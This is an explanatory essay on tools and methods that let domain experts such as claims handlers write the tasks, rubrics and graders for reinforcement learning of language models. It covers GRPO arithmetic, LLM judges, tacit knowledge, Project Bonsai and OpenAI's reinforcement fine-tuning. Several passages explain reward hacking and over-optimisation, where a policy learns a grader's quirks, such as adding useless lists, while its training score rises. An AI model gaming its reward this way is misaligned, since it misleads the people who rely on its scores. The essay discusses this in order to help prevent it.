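# Tools that let domain experts shape the reinforcement learning of language models

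## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and where an expert can contribute

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. AI companies used it early on to make chatbots more helpful, and then to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They are now extending it to ordinary professional work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and answering medical questions.

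Whoever sets the tasks and the scores decides what the model learns. For professional work, the natural candidates are domain experts such as doctors, lawyers and accountants, who know the work but may never have written code. There is already a market for their knowledge. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that a single training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. One founder told them that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more than machine-learning skill when creating training tasks. But most of the software for turning an expert's knowledge into a score is designed for engineers.

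### One claim letter, trained two ways

Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft replies to claims. A customer reports a kitchen floor ruined by water from a pipe. The insurance contract covers burst pipes but not slow leaks, and the adjuster has not yet visited.

The older method is supervised fine-tuning. For example, an experienced claims handler writes the reply that should be sent. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in that reply more probable given the tokens before it. After training on enough replies, the model writes much like the handler. The handler needs no new skill, since writing these letters is already their job.

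The model learns only a limited amount from imitation, though. The RLHF Book, the online version of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token imitation, which provides one specific answer to copy, with methods that score whole responses. Scoring gives the model information about what makes one answer better than another and which answers to avoid.

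In reinforcement learning, the model writes the letters instead of the handler. It writes eight replies to the same claim, a grader gives each one a number, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make letters like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, so the customer's insurance document is always "the contract" here. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including any records the model looks up. Its *reward* is the number it receives from the *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person.

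The *environment* is the simulated workplace, including its tools, data and rules for what each action does. For insurance claims, it might be a copy of the insurer's software in which the model can open the contract, view photographs and request an inspection. A *task* is one assignment in that environment, consisting of a prompt, a starting state and a grader. According to Barber and Denain, one simulated application can support hundreds of tasks. They also warn that people in the field use the two words loosely, and that some say "environment" for a package holding a single task.

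### From scores to a changed model

A reward of 0.4 means little by itself. It might be the best the model has ever done on a hard claim or a poor showing on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, deals with this by comparing each rollout with the others for the same task. It gives rollout *i* an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

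Here r_i is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 or 16 rollouts as the conventional group size, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the handler has written a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each worth some points. A letter earns 4 points for applying the right clause of the contract, 4 for not promising payment before the adjuster's visit, and 2 for telling the customer which documents to send and by when. The reward is the points earned divided by the 10 available. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula for medical and scientific questions.

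| Letter | What it gets right | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything | 1.0 | +1.67 |
| B | The clause only | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| C | No promise of payment, nothing else | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| D | The documents only | 0.2 | −1.00 |

The mean is 0.5. The differences from it are 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and their squares sum to 0.36. Dividing that sum by four gives 0.09, and the square root is 0.3. Dividing each difference by 0.3 gives the last column. A positive advantage makes the letter more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. (Software that divides the sum by three instead of four would give letter A +1.44. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) If all four letters had earned the same reward, there would be nothing to compare, which is a problem the next section covers.

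The table leaves out some things an expert would care about. Letters B and C fail in different ways, one by promising money and the other by misreading the contract, but they receive the same push because a numerical score doesn't record the reason for it. GRPO also assigns the same value to every token of a response, as Lambert explains, so an excellent opening paragraph in letter D is pushed down along with the rest.

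Small edits to the rubric can also matter a good deal. Suppose the handler decides that promising payment is the worst mistake and raises that criterion from 4 points to 8. The rewards become 1.0, 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14. The mean is still 0.5, but letter C is now above it, with an advantage of +0.22. Training would therefore make a letter that applies the wrong clause more likely, at least until better letters become common enough to raise the average. The handler surely did not intend this, and could discover it in a minute by rescoring the four letters, if the software allows it.

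Engineers also choose whether to divide by the standard deviation, a step that some variants of GRPO leave out. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Bay and Yearick worked out that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. By that formula, with the division, a task that the model solves once in eight tries gets about 66% of the weight of one it solves four times in eight. Without the division, it gets about 44%. Lambert sees a case for each option. Dividing gives relatively more weight to tasks on which the rollouts nearly all agree, which looks like a bias, but those can include the hardest tasks, where a rare success is worth learning from. An expert who contributes difficult claims would probably want to know which setting is used.

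### Where the score comes from

Automatic checks are the simplest source of rewards. A program compares the model's answer with a known one, or runs a test, and gives a fixed reward if the answer passes and nothing if it fails. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In the claims example, a program could check whether the letter's decision (covered, not covered, or awaiting inspection) matches the one on file, but it can't check whether the letter is clear or kind. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, recommends such checks wherever possible because they are faster, cheaper and more consistent than asking a model to judge. Even in mathematics, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to verify an answer does not determine what else to reward, or how much.

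Rewards learned from human preferences cover qualities that no program can check. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Thousands of these choices train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. It then scores new rollouts without human input. The expert only has to choose, which is easy, but the reward model has to infer the reasons. Gunjal and colleagues note that these reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons.

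Rubrics make the reasons explicit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria, each scored separately, with a weighted sum combining the scores into a reward. During training, an *LLM judge*, a language model that acts as the grader, usually decides whether each rollout meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues observe that an automatic check is a rubric with one criterion, and in practice people mix the two. In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security. Half the reward comes from an exact match on a "yes", "no" or "needs review" label, and the other half comes from a second model that rates the explanation between 0 and 1 against a written scale. The same setup would work for insurance claims if the fields were relabeled.

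A rubric gives its author less control than it seems to, because the judge has to interpret it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific rubrics under five judges, and the choice of judge alone made the results vary substantially. The points that the rubric's author assigns may not determine the score either. Gunjal and colleagues compared a version that added up the points by formula with one in which the judge read all the criteria and gave an overall rating. The overall rating did better, but it leaves the trade-offs between criteria to the judge. With the formula, a handler can at least see why letter C scored 0.57.

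Gunjal and colleagues tested fairly directly how much this improves on simply copying experts. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, holding out 1,000 conversations for the test and using 3,500 others for training.

| Training method | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
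| Reinforcement learning, judge gives a rating with no expert material | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge applies the physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

Reinforcement learning with an unguided judge scored only 3.5 points higher than imitation. The gain was far larger when the judge had a reference answer or a rubric, which suggests that expert material is more useful for grading the model's answers than as text for it to imitate. The comparison favours rubrics, though, because the test is also scored with physicians' rubrics from the same collection. It also covers only one model, which has seven billion parameters and is small by present standards.

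Supervised fine-tuning is still useful when a good example is easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing use of it for teaching models to alternate between thinking and calling tools.

### Where an expert can enter

An expert can affect this process at five points, though most projects use experts at one or two of them. The standard for full involvement is a *first-class participant*, an expert who can directly specify, inspect, test and revise the training signal, and see what each change does to the model. In practice, this means the following:

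| Entry point | What it settles for the claims model | What a first-class participant can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Whether the model practises on routine leaks or disputed ones | Add, reword and remove tasks, and see how the model does on each |
| Building the environment | Which records the model can open, and what happens when it requests an inspection | Correct the tools, data and rules, and work through a task as the model would |
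| Writing the grader | Which criteria count, and for how much | Write the criteria, run them on real letters, and change them when the scores look wrong |
| Commenting on rollouts | Which of the eight letters are good, and why | Read whole attempts, mark the step that went wrong, and have that comment alter the reward |
| Inspecting the trained model | Whether it is fit to write to customers | Try new claims, compare versions, and connect a change in behaviour to a change in the training signal |

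A handler who emails a list of criteria to an engineer contributes to the grader but is not a first-class participant. If the engineer's version rewards letter C, the handler will not find out until the model is writing such letters, and may not find out even then. A person could meet the standard for the grader without working on the environment, whose software raises its own difficulties.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a common open-source program for reinforcement learning of language models, requires the reward to be a trained reward model or a Python function that returns a list of numbers, and most claims handlers can't write either. It also takes a long time to see the effect of a change. The introductory example in the documentation runs for about a day on eight graphics processors, even though the model is small (half a billion parameters) and the reward only favors answers close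 to 20 characters long.

OpenAI's service came closer. In its example, the long instruction to the judge is in plain English, and a security officer could have written it. It contains the company's security policy, a five-step scale and some scored sample answers. Users could pause training, try out an intermediate version of the model, look for answers that the grader scored too leniently or too harshly, and revise the grader. The guide also warns users to check the finished model for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the task's author intended. But users still had to put the grader into a structured configuration file, and the method requires experts to agree on what an ideal answer is. OpenAI has since closed the platform to new users and is winding it down. Barber and Denain heard of interest in environments with tools for inspecting rollouts and changing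 them to give feedback, but their interviewees had researchers in mind as the users.

People who want expert knowledge in the training process disagree about how many of the five entry points an expert should occupy. Some think experts should create the training themselves, including the environments, using software that spares them from writing code. Others think experts should compare, correct and comment, while engineers turn those judgements into graders and environments. A third group would have language models write the criteria and environments from documents and examples, with experts supplying the source material or approving the result. Gunjal and colleagues' experiment offers some early support for this third view. Rubrics that a language model wrote with access to reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as the physicians' own rubrics, while rubrics it wrote without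 them led to 32.0%.

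## Why expert judgement is harder to turn into a reward than into labelled examples

An experienced claims handler can usually tell a good letter from a bad one. To train a model on that ability, someone has to express the handler's judgement in a grader. Philosophers in the mid-twentieth century asked how far such judgement can be made explicit, and computer scientists faced the question again in the 1970s. People often cite both groups for more than they showed.

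### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) began *Tacit Knowing* with the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to say how, and may even have a mistaken theory about it. He argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the details without attending to them, which is why a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

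He thought recognition works in the same way. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks but can't use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. The British police had a file of 550 facial features, such as different eyes, lips and chins. A witness picked out the features closest to the face they remembered, and the police assembled these into a likeness, which was still only one clue among others.

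These examples show that people can rely on knowledge they can't state, but not that nobody could ever state it. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, though he thought they always left out the knack of coordinating them. It is also unclear how much of a particular job is tacit. Most of his examples involve perception or bodily skill, whereas a claims handler works partly from a written contract and can point to the clause that settles a case.

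Some knowledge goes unstated only because the expert doesn't think to mention it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured this for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared their explanations with a list of 46 steps compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questioning. The sample is tiny, but the missing steps could evidently be put into words, since they were on the list. A good interviewer could probably recover a fair amount of what seems to be tacit knowledge.

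### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The builders of expert systems did interviews of this sort. An expert system reproduced a specialist's reasoning with if–then rules, which a "knowledge engineer" worked out with the specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, an expert system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers drew up its 55 rules by going through 100 cases with an expert in lung physiology. As they added rules, they ran more cases, and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far sometimes surprised or frustrated the expert. On 150 new cases, PUFF's final version agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the researchers required.

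Feigenbaum concluded that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but that a second person could uncover this knowledge by working painstakingly through many specific problems. Later builders of expert systems, often citing him, called the slow extraction of rules the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

PUFF is an odd example of a bottleneck, since it took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 weeks of engineering work. It does show that extracting expert knowledge takes real cases and usually a second person, and that experts discover what their rules imply by watching them fail. It doesn't show that some knowledge can't be extracted. Its success also doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because a policy changes during training to suit its grader, while PUFF's rules didn't change the patients' lungs they were used to assess.

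### How much fits into written criteria

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares written criteria with judgements that came without reasons. The researchers collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as whether a project accepted a programmer's code, whether an examiner granted a patent and whether a conference accepted a paper. They tried to predict the judgements with simple programs, then with programs plus written criteria that a language model applied, and finally with a model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes.

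Compared with the directly trained model, programs and criteria together captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%. Results on some individual tasks were worse than for their field as a whole, and in software engineering the shortfall ranged from 8% to 28%.

The researchers do not call the shortfall tacit knowledge, because they ruled out only some of the other explanations. "Law" here includes the outcomes of patent applications, which are quite different from whether a client received sound advice. Algorithms found the criteria by searching the data, and the researchers allowed for any that the search had missed. The percentages therefore estimate how much of the experts' judgement could be put into words, and an expert writing criteria from memory might capture less. Still, judgements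 given without reasons contained information that the best available criteria missed. When Spangher and colleagues put more emphasis on the stated criteria, their models lost more of the unstated preference.

Examples can also carry knowledge that experts leave out of their explanations. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used 700 tutoring conversations that each ended with a child's mistake in mathematics, and to which expert teachers had written replies. GPT-4o read examples of novice and expert replies and wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Groups of about 90 novices then replied to children's mistakes, each group using different guidance. Those given the inferred steps came closer to the experts' scores than those given steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. GPT-4o also scored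 the replies and may have favoured those based on its own advice, although the researchers checked its ratings against those of experienced tutors.

### From a label to a reward

A label is an expert's recorded judgement on one case. For the kitchen floor ruined by a leaking pipe, it could be the reply the handler would send, or just the decision "awaiting inspection". The handler writes a label after reading the file, but a reward has to cover letters that don't exist yet. Some of the likely faults are familiar, such as applying the wrong clause or promising money too early. A policy can also make mistakes that no colleague would, such as citing an inspection report that doesn't exist. The handler has probably never needed a rule against that, because professional standards developed around the mistakes people make. A policy's mistakes also change during training, so a grader that suits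 early letters may not suit later ones.

An expert can label the better of two letters without explaining why, but a reward has to come from something that can run many thousands of times. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a team at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 reworded search queries. Training then used some 79,000 questions with eight rewordings each, or about 632,000 attempts to score. An expert who spent a minute on each would need more than five years of full-time work.

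The rule doesn't have to be in words, though. A reward model trained on the expert's unexplained choices can stand in for the expert while the language model is trained, as a *proxy reward model*. It may preserve some of what the expert can't say, as the directly trained model did for Spangher and colleagues, but the handler can't read it to find out why one letter ranked below another.

Training can also amplify a mistake in a reward more than a mistake in a label. If the handler writes 500 sample letters and carelessly promises payment in one, the other 499 counteract the mistake. Suppose the handler writes a rubric instead, and the LLM judge awards the points for listing documents to any letter with a list, even if the claim doesn't need those documents. If the untrained policy adds a useless list one time in a hundred, it will write about 40 such letters in a single pass through 500 claims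 with eight rollouts each. Any of them that is otherwise as good as the other letters for the same claim will score higher than they do, so training makes useless lists more common, and the next pass has more of them to reward.

Only some grading errors grow in this way. A judge that adds 0.1 to the score of every letter about the same claim does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Labels can also cause harm, since a handler who promises payment in all 500 letters will teach the model to do the same. A grading error is dangerous when it ranks rollouts in the wrong order and the policy can learn to exploit it. Such an error can't be detected from the training score because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, that score is bound to rise whether the policy has improved or has only learned the grader's quirks. If the expert's own assessment falls while the score rises, the result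 is *over-optimisation*.

Another handler can check a label by reading it. Checking a reward properly requires a training run to see what behaviour it produces, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that these runs tend to take longer than supervised ones. Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, cites earlier experiments in which domain experts were unwilling to wait more than about five seconds for a system to retrain. The handler can catch some mistakes in the meantime by rescoring old letters. But those letters come from the policy before training, and the letters that would expose a flaw may not exist yet.

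### Ranking the near-misses

To write a sample reply, the handler needs to know what a good letter looks like, but does not have to decide which of two bad letters is worse, because neither would be sent. That decision matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, as a simple probability calculation shows.

Suppose that the grader gives 1 to a letter that is fit to send and 0 to any other. The policy writes a fit letter with probability p, and it writes each of the G letters in a group independently. The chance that all of them pass is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance that every letter gets the same score is the sum:

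p^G + (1 − p)^G

Bansal and colleagues work this out for a hard task with p = 0.1 and G = 8. The first term is 0.00000001, which is negligible, and the second is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. So in 43% of groups, every reward equals the group's average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the eight letters. The same formula gives the other figures here:

| Chance that a letter passes | All 8 letters score alike | All 16 letters score alike |
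|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |

The table is symmetric, so a task that the policy gets right 90% of the time also wastes 43% of groups of eight. Larger groups help, but writing and grading 16 letters takes twice as much work as eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, draws new samples to replace groups whose answers all get the same score, but only after the model has generated the wasted ones. No group size is large enough if the policy never succeeds, so OpenAI tells users that reinforcement fine-tuning can't improve a model with a 0% success rate on the task.

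The usual remedy is partial credit. If all eight letters are unfit to send but one applies the right clause, a rubric can score that letter above the rest, and the policy can still learn from the group. In the Vanguard experiment, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups when the reward was pass/fail. A graded automatic measure of search quality raised this to 41.4%, and adding the experts' criteria raised it slightly, to as much as 44.6%.

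Random numbers would be enough to make scores differ. An expert is needed to put the scores in the right order, and in that experiment only the versions that included the experts' criteria produced better search results than the original questions.

Getting the order right is hard because the weights rank every combination of results a letter can have. Ten yes-or-no criteria give 1,024 combinations, and the handler may have firm opinions about only a few dozen. The weights determine how the rest rank, which is how doubling the points for not promising payment lifted a letter with the wrong clause above the average in the earlier example. An expert who has only ever had to decide whether a letter is fit to send may never have thought about most of these comparisons.

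### When reinforcement learning asks less of the expert

Labels have problems too. Pinhanez argued that labelling reduces an expert's knowledge to inputs and outputs, and that a machine can't be expected to reconstruct the knowledge from them. People who label data get bored and make mistakes, and their concepts shift over time. (A shift that comes from seeing and grading more outputs is called *criteria drift*.) Experts in particular seem to dislike the work. Pinhanez was predicting a winter for deep learning that never came, so models have evidently learned more from simple examples than he expected. But his complaints about the labelling itself still seem reasonable, and they apply equally to an expert who scores rollouts by hand. He also noted that people who teach machines tend to encourage them and avoid being too harsh, which is a problem if their feedback is the reward.

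There are also tasks for which a reward is easier to supply than labelled examples, most clearly those where the expert knows the right answer but can't fully explain how they reached it. To teach diagnostic reasoning by imitation, a doctor would have to write it out, and might omit much of it, as the surgeons who taught the cricothyrotomy left out most of their decisions. With a reward for the correct diagnosis, the doctor supplies only the answer, and the policy learns how to reach it. OpenAI lists diagnosis from a patient's history among the best uses of its method, and suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples.

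One condition for this to work is that the answer is hard to guess. A model that picks at random among "covered", "not covered" and "awaiting inspection" will be right a third of the time, and the reward will then reinforce whatever bad reasoning came before the guess. OpenAI recommends splitting the categories more finely or asking for open-ended answers. It also advises checking that experts reach the same answers when they work independently and have only the information the model will have. A claims handler who knows that a certain plumber's reports are unreliable would fail this test without realising it, because the model doesn't have that knowledge.

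Existing labels can sometimes become rewards with little extra work. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a blog post by a self-described "recovering domain expert", describes a supervised dataset that the writer had made by extracting facts from press releases by hand. In the simplest conversion, the press releases become the tasks, and the model is rewarded when its output matches the facts already extracted. Further checks can penalise the model for naming a province that the press release never mentioned. The success of reference answers in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment suggests that longer answers may also be usable as rewards.

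Grading may also be easier than demonstrating when the expert can recognise good work but would struggle to produce it, or would need days to do so. Polanyi's witness, who can pick out a face but not describe it, is in roughly this position. How much expert time grading saves on the same cases is largely unmeasured, and the saving could disappear if the expert must then explain their grades well enough for a program to repeat them.

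Insurance claims work includes some tasks with recorded outcomes and some without. The insurer's files already record how thousands of old claims ended, so the claims handler may have to do little more than check that the files are sound before they are used to reward correct decisions. The files don't show which letters were worded well or badly, because they contain only the letters that someone judged fit to send.

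## The view that experts should author the training themselves

If a claims handler already knows which letters are good, paying an engineer to turn that knowledge into a grader looks wasteful. The Microsoft researchers Simard, Amershi and colleagues made the fullest argument for removing the engineer before today's chatbots existed, in *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (2017). They estimated that the world had tens of thousands of machine-learning experts, hundreds of thousands of data scientists and tens of millions of domain experts. Many of the jobs people want a model to do are small and local, such as helping one paralegal sift through hundreds of thousands of briefs. The researchers argued that there will never be enough machine-learning experts to build a model for each job, so the domain experts will have to do it.

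The other part of the argument is about handovers. In the process that Simard and colleagues describe, someone with a problem writes labelling guidelines and pays outsiders to label perhaps 50,000 examples. After reading the labels, this person often finds the guidelines were wrong and starts again. Later a machine-learning expert picks an algorithm, engineers adjust the inputs, and after a test on live traffic, everyone may have to go back to the beginning. One round takes weeks. People change jobs in the meantime, and nobody records why the labels look as they do. When a host at a Microsoft conference in 2016 asked the audience for their worst nightmare, the first answer was a good model that nobody could reproduce. The researchers thought a single person with the right tools could own the whole process.

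They called the study of such tools *machine teaching*. Its goal is to make the teacher more productive, rather than to improve the learner as in machine-learning research.

They also thought people could learn to teach machines. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write Tetris. All said yes, and most expected to finish within a month. A handful of machine-learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils in that time. The researchers thought the engineers were more confident because programmers learn, over six to twelve months of practice, to break a big problem into pieces small enough to finish. Teachers of machines could learn the same habit without studying the mathematics of learning algorithms.

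### The principles of machine teaching

Simard and colleagues compare a learning algorithm to a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a particular processor. Programmers rarely think about the processor. Similarly, a teacher would express what they know in a teaching language, and any suitable algorithm could turn it into a model. The researchers accept that a specialist who tunes the algorithm by hand will always get better performance, but they think the saving in human effort is worth it.

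The teaching language should therefore stay the same when the algorithm changes. It should also be complete, meaning that if a teacher can see a meaningful difference between two documents, the toolmaker must provide a way to express it. The teacher needs a large, varied pool of unlabelled examples to search, since deliberate searching turns up cases that random sampling would miss. For instance, someone teaching a model to spot recipes could search for sources of protein and find recipes that use insects. The tool should save every label, definition and change, as programmers save versions of their code.

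Teachers should also build a concept out of smaller ones, because they change their minds. Someone teaching a model to find web pages about gardening might first count botanical gardens and later decide against it. If they have labelled every page as "gardening" or "not gardening", they must find and relabel the affected pages. If botanical gardens are a separate sub-concept, they change only its relationship to gardening. A claims handler who decides that a slow leak that suddenly bursts counts as a burst pipe would want to make that change just as easily.

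The teacher works in a loop, looking for an example the model gets wrong and adding it to the training set. If the model still can't fit the examples, the teacher checks for a mistaken label. If the labels are right, the teacher gives the model some way to make the distinction it is missing. This is close to how Feigenbaum's engineers built PUFF case by case, except that here the expert works alone.

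*Machine Teaching* is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its examples are mostly models that sort or label text, and it excludes problems where labelled data is plentiful. It also identifies a difficulty that its successors never fully solved. A teaching language that is too weak forces the expert to assemble a huge number of parts, but with one as expressive as a programming language, "the teachers have to become engineers".

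Some evidence suggests that people without technical training can do the teaching. *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) cites an earlier study by Simard's group in which participants with machine-learning expertise had no advantage over the others. In a follow-up, training videos of three to five minutes brought new teachers up to the level of experienced ones. Pinhanez pointed to the hundreds of thousands of chatbots that people who knew very little about machine learning had built by typing sample sentences and attaching an action to each. He conceded that the simplicity that made this possible also limited how much the chatbots could know.

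### Project Bonsai

Project Bonsai applied these ideas to reinforcement learning. Its founder, Mark Hammond, had worked in a neuroscience laboratory at Yale, where he noticed that scientists trained animals one step at a time. Microsoft bought his company, Bonsai, in 2018. In *Machine teaching*, an article on Microsoft's blog, Hammond complains that most people who train models "throw fastballs at the system", whereas a child learning baseball would start with the ball on a tee. The article includes lawyers, accountants, nurses and forklift operators among the people who could do the teaching.

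Bonsai's actual customers mostly ran industrial machinery. They wrote a lesson plan in a special language called Inkling, and the platform chose the learning algorithm. Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1* shows the process on a toy problem, a plate on three motorised arms that has to keep a ball in its centre. The user's program has these parts:

- The state is what the model can observe, in this case the ball's position and velocity.
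- The action is what it can do, which is to tilt the plate in two directions.
- A concept is a skill to learn, here called "MoveToCenter". A harder problem would have several.
- The curriculum defines how the model practises the concept, including which simulator it uses. Lessons can make the practice gradually harder.
- The goals define success. An "avoid" goal tells the model to keep the ball from going beyond 80% of the plate's radius, and a "drive" goal tells it to bring the ball to the centre and keep it there.

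The user never writes a reward formula, because the platform derives the rewards from the goals. Revising them is also easy. In Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 3*, there is an obstacle on the plate, and the user teaches the model to avoid it by adding one line:

`avoid HitObstacle: State.obstacle_distance in Goal.RangeBelow(Cushion)`

Running that tutorial cost about a dollar in computing. During training, a chart showed how fully the model was meeting each goal, next to an animation of the simulated plate. The user could stop training when the lines flattened and then test the model on randomly generated scenarios. Apart from the simulator, this comes close to first-class participation, since one person could complete the whole cycle within about an hour.

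The simulator is a large exception. The new line works only if the simulator outputs the distance to the obstacle. Microsoft told customers that they needed a simulation to use Bonsai and that building one from scratch took a lot of expertise. Many customers connected existing engineering software instead. The training course in Microsoft's *[Z] Past Reference* covered Inkling and lesson design, but also a Python toolkit, checking simulators for accuracy and running many copies of them in the cloud, much of which a forklift operator would have found difficult.

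It is also harder to check whether an insurance letter meets a goal. A handler could easily write "avoid promising payment before the adjuster's visit" in the style of Inkling, but no sensor can detect a promise in a letter the way the plate's sensors locate the ball. An LLM judge can now read the letter and decide, though much less reliably than a sensor measures distance.

### What Bonsai's customers achieved

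An early project at Siemens came closest to experts authoring the training themselves. According to Bonsai's press release *Unique deep reinforcement learning platform combines the best of human and machine* (2018), Siemens's own subject-matter experts trained a model to calibrate a computer-controlled machine tool more than 30 times faster than an expert operator. A research centre in Virginia estimated the speedup, and the machine was in a test environment.

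SCG, a Thai company, was the first customer to use Bonsai's results in production. Designing manufacturing processes had taken experienced engineers in its chemicals division several months, and Microsoft reported that the work now took a week. SCG had already built its own simulator, and its AI lead engineer said that "our team actually did the coding". One would not expect a nurse or an accountant to do that.

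At PepsiCo, a model learned to run the machines that make Cheetos, adjusting them when the cornmeal changed. Microsoft's white paper *Teaching intelligence* reports that in late 2020 the model was certified as a "medium expert operator" in a research plant. The experts contributed their knowledge but did not author the training themselves. According to Microsoft's *More perfect Cheetos*, developers programmed the system and created the simulation, drawing on the knowledge of operators and PepsiCo's engineers. *How PepsiCo makes the perfect Cheetos with the help of Autonomous AI*, by the contractor Fractal, reports that AI specialists built the simulator from recorded production runs and worked out the reward with help from process experts and operators.

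All of these accounts come from companies promoting a product or their own project, and none compares training that experts wrote with training that engineers wrote after interviewing experts. The accounts make it fairly plausible that expert knowledge helped, but they are weak evidence that experts who can't program could have done the job alone. PepsiCo's project seems to better support the view that engineers should do the building.

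In February 2023, Mackie's *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* relayed a report from The Information that Microsoft had cut a team known internally as Project Bonsai. Microsoft laid off about 100 people, according to a summary of the same report in cryptonewz's *Microsoft Pulls the Plug on Industrial Metaverse Team*. An unnamed source in the report said Microsoft wanted projects that would earn meaningful revenue sooner. Support for the platform ended on 19 October 2023, according to Binance's *Microsoft to Shut Down AI-Based Drone Simulation Software Airsim* (2023).

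Microsoft's public statement that month, quoted in Greener's (2023) *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects*, gave no reason for the closure. Greener thinks the company's partnership with OpenAI drew attention away from Bonsai, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* gives the same explanation. Whatever the reason, the closure is little evidence about whether experts can teach, but it left customers with lesson plans written in a discontinued product's language. Simard and colleagues had hoped for a teaching language with an international standard, like those for programming languages. Such a standard would have prevented this sort of loss.

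### A security questionnaire in JSON

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning divides the work in much the same way, but for language models. The user supplies tasks and a grader, and OpenAI handles the algorithm and the hardware. OpenAI's example, the model that answers customers' questions about a fictional company's security, shows how much of this work an expert could have done.

Half of the reward there depends on a label and half on a short explanation. A "string check" compares the label with the one on file, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scores the explanation. All of this sits in a file in JSON, a format for structured data that consists of nested brackets, field names and quotation marks. One line combines the two scores:

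`"calculate_output": "0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation"`

Suppose a customer asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The company's policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review". The judge's instructions include four sample explanations on this subject, with the correct score for each. The table below pairs each explanation with a label that a model might plausibly choose. The last column shows the result of multiplying the two scores, which OpenAI's formulas also allow.

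| Label | Explanation | Label score | Explanation score | Reward with OpenAI's formula | Reward if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs review | Stored data is encrypted, but data in transit needs a review | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Needs review | All data is protected with encryption | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Needs review | Data is not encrypted in transit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes | Data is encrypted both in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

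OpenAI's formula still gives half marks to an answer that tells the customer something the policy doesn't support, because the answer's label is right. A security officer might well object. Multiplying the scores removes those marks, but then the last two answers tie, and a model that produced only answers like these would have nothing to learn from. The officer is the right person to make this choice and needs only simple arithmetic to make it. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends this kind of test, in which the user checks that the grader ranks several answers in the same order as human experts do. However, the instructions for running a grader on a sample answer are in Python.

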